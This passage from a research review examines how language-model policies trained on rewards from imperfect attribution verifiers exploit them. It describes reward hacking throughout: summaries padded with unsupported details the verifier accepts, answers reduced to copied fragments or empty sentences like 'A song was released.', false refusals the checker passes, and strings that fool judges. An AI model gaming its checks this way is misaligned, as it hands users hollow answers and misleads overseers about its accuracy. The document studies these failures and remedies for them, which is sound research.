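Other results fit the theory less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although the theory predicts only slower learning at a J of 0.4. *Noise-corrected GRPO* found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors, depending on the model. It used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, either of which can turn a delay into a permanent loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai et al., 2025) found damage outside the training task as well. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a science test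 fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after it was trained on noisy math rewards.

### A summarizer rewarded by an NLI model

Roit, Ferret and colleagues ran an early test with an attribution verifier in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023). They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward was the log-probability of entailment from the NLI model in *TRUE*, combined with a KL penalty. Three people then rated each of 100 summaries and were told to answer "no" if it departed even slightly from the article.

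The table compares the model before reinforcement learning with two trained versions. The third row gives a minimum FPR, calculated from the first two rows. It assumes the verifier accepted every supported summary, so that only the remaining acceptances were false positives.

| | Before | Weak KL penalty | Strong KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the verifier accepts | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
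| Ratings that find the summary supported | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Minimum FPR | 50% | 88% | 72% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

The verifier's J on the original summaries was at most 0.50, but human-judged support rose 29 points, almost as much as the verifier's score, which rose 31. This is good evidence that training a policy on a mediocre verifier's reward can keep it closer to its source.

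During training, the policy also stopped making most of the errors that the verifier could detect. This raised the verifier's FPR to at least 88%, which leaves a J of at most 0.12 and little signal for further training. The hypothetical blind-spot example in the theory shows the same pattern. The first row covers the whole test set and the second only 100 summaries, but sampling error in the ratings would move the 88% by only two or three points.

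A developer who looked only at accepted summaries would have missed this change. At least 57% of accepted summaries were unsupported before training and at least 40% after it, so the verifier may have seemed to improve. The share fell because the policy wrote more supported summaries, not because the verifier rejected more of the unsupported ones.

Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries by the weak-penalty model that a majority of raters found unsupported. In 28, the model had added a name, number, place or role that was not in the article, and the verifier had accepted most of these. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a post he had held but the article did not mention. The errors that remained after training thus included the type that an NLI model would miss because of facts it had already learned.

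The summaries also became shorter and somewhat vaguer. Of 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, 27 had lost a detail and 13 had replaced a specific statement with a broader one, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of that they landed in Florida. Readers' ratings of these single-sentence summaries still improved. The share of favorable ratings rose from 35% to 61% for conciseness and from 62% to 78% for covering the important points. Verbatim copying increased only a little. A much smaller policy, with 220 million parameters, did worse and learned to write summaries about half as long as the reference ones.

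### Longer answers rewarded by MiniCheck

Longer answers give a policy more room to avoid difficult claims. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained four models with up to 9 billion parameters to answer questions from retrieved passages, using the share of sentences that MiniCheck 7B accepted as the reward. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need several facts to answer. "Copied" is the share of words that fall in runs of five or more also found in the passages. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

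| Training | Reward | Copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| MiniCheck reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the plain reward, the policy copied short pieces of the passages and did little else. Llama-3.1-8B's most frequent sentences instead became "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which earned a reward of 99.8 but contained almost none of the expected answers.

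A perfect verifier would also have rewarded most of this copying, because copied sentences usually do have support. In RAGTruth's human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences contain an error, compared with 12.2% of sentences that models wrote themselves. A better verifier would not fix the problem, which comes from rewarding the share of supported sentences regardless of what they tell the reader.

Across all models and test sets, 47% of the refusals by policies with the copying penalty were for questions that the passages answered at least in part. In these cases, the claim that the passages lack the answer is false. The reward stayed at 92.0 on ASQA although nearly two thirds of the answers were refusals, so MiniCheck 7B must have accepted most of these refusals. It was apparently unreliable at checking claims about what a source does not contain.

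Sentences that the policies wrote themselves became more reliable. After training with the KL penalty, their error rate fell from 4.7% to 3.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 17.9% to 12.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five test sets and judged by Gemma 4, which was not used in training. But three of the four models wrote fewer supported sentences of their own, and two LLM judges that compared whole answers preferred the untrained models to those trained with the KL penalty.

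Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if less than half of it is copied, MiniCheck accepts it given the passages, and MiniCheck rejects it given the question alone. The last condition excludes sentences like "A song was released," which need no evidence. The researchers also compare each sentence with all the others in the group, so an empty sentence in a good answer no longer gets the reward for the whole answer.

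With these changes, Qwen3.5-9B copied less than before training and wrote 3.0 supported sentences of its own per answer instead of 2.2. Human annotators who did not know which model had written which sentence found 24.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. This is the best evidence so far that training with MiniCheck can raise human-judged support in longer answers, but it applies to the revised reward, not the plain one. The revised reward also made the models less likely to refuse, even when the passages lacked the answer.

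### Research agents rewarded by LLM judges

Developers of research agents now use similar rewards, with less evidence about what they do. Xie and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, have GPT-5 mini fetch each cited page and label the citation as supported, unsupported or unknown. The factual score f is the share of supported citations among those with a definite label, and a report without citations gets zero. If q is the score for the quality of the report, the reward is

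R = 0.75 × q + 0.25 × f × q

Multiplying f by q prevents perfect citations from making up for a bad report. It also limits what a policy can gain by exploiting the verifier, since raising f from 0 to 1 adds at most a quarter of a point. However, an "unknown" verdict carries no penalty, so a policy could raise f by replacing unsupported citations with ones the judge cannot decide on. QUEST's benchmark scores measure the effect of the whole training recipe, so they do not show whether this happens or whether people would find the citations better supported.

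*Thomson* (2026) narrows what the verifier has to read by checking each claim only against the citations in its own paragraph, and *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) limits the policy to 12 citations per paragraph. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses one model to judge both the citations and the rest of the report, so a weakness in that model can affect both parts of the reward.

Evaluation can also hide over-optimization. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trains a search agent with a small reward model for faithfulness and then uses the same model to evaluate the result, so a higher score could mean either better reasoning or better exploitation of the reward model. Roit and colleagues avoided this problem by using human ratings, and Pham and colleagues by using both human labels and a separate judge.

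### How far the results from code apply

The experiments with code support the direction of the theory, and Roit and colleagues' results agree with it, since a positive J was enough for real improvement. The finding that training tolerates 20% noise is harder to apply to attribution verifiers. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, whereas a verifier that misreads a certain phrasing will misread it whenever the policy uses it. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments do not model such persistent errors.

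Code also offers fewer ways to avoid the task. A policy can raise its share of supported sentences by leaving out the difficult ones, whereas it cannot pass more unit tests by attempting less of the problem. The MiniCheck reward produced 14-word answers, and the code experiments showed no equivalent.

Some of the gains in code may also come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Early answers by Qwen3 8B often ran out of space before they reached a code block, and training penalized a missing block even when the test verdicts were pure noise. Qwen models are also unusual in how much they can gain from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that one of them gained 21.4 points on a math test from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama models gained little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

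### Remedies

#### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the TPR and FPR, the simplest correction is to replace the reward r with (r − FPR) / J. For the verifier with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.25, an accepted claim gets a reward of 1.25 and a rejected one gets −0.42. On average, a supported claim earns 1 and an unsupported one 0, as with a perfect verifier. The correction has to come after GRPO standardizes the rewards, since standardizing would otherwise cancel it.

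Dividing by J also magnifies noise, almost fivefold at GPT-4-turbo's error rates on ExpertQA. Cai and colleagues therefore tested a second method that needs only the false-negative rate. They estimated this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small extra verifier. The method raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

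Neither method addresses a blind spot in the verifier. After the first correction, an unsupported claim that the verifier passes 90% of the time would still earn an average reward of 1.08, which is more than a supported claim would earn. Zhu and Kang found that the second method failed on wrong answers generated by the model itself, even when it used the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method on errors that a policy can exploit.

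#### Retraining the verifier

A verifier's blind spots can also be targeted directly by retraining it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short strings that a judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the runs that had previously collapsed no longer did. But another search found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining would probably have to continue for as long as the policy keeps changing.

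Reinforcement learning can also make a verifier worse at identifying incorrect sentences, the task that matters most here. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trained verifiers this way and tracked their F1 score on incorrect sentences. The score fell steadily in two versions and rose only in a third, which earned an extra reward for catching incorrect sentences and a penalty for missing them.

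Training labels also limit a verifier's accuracy. *HARPO* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter reward model on human labels from RAGTruth, whose annotators overlooked many errors. A verifier trained on these labels may learn to overlook the same errors, and would then not penalize a policy for making them.

#### Fresh checks during training

Egashira and colleagues tested the most direct remedy, replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and the flawed verifier kept accepting everything, so nearly all of the useful signal came from the perfect verifier.

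A careful human reader is the closest thing to a perfect verifier for attribution. Each training step in the arithmetic experiment used 256 answers, so having people check one step in ten over 500 steps would take 12,800 verdicts, and checking every second step would take 64,000. Yue and colleagues estimated a cost of about a dollar per verdict, which would be affordable for single claims. Reports of 40 claims each would raise the totals to 512,000 and 2.56 million verdicts.

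People also make mistakes, especially on long sources, so many verdicts would need more than one reader. Human feedback has been used during training for summarization. Roit and colleagues recount that Stiennon and colleagues (2020) repeatedly collected human comparisons of the current policy's summaries and retrained the reward model on them. However, those comparisons measured which summary people preferred, not whether the source supported it.
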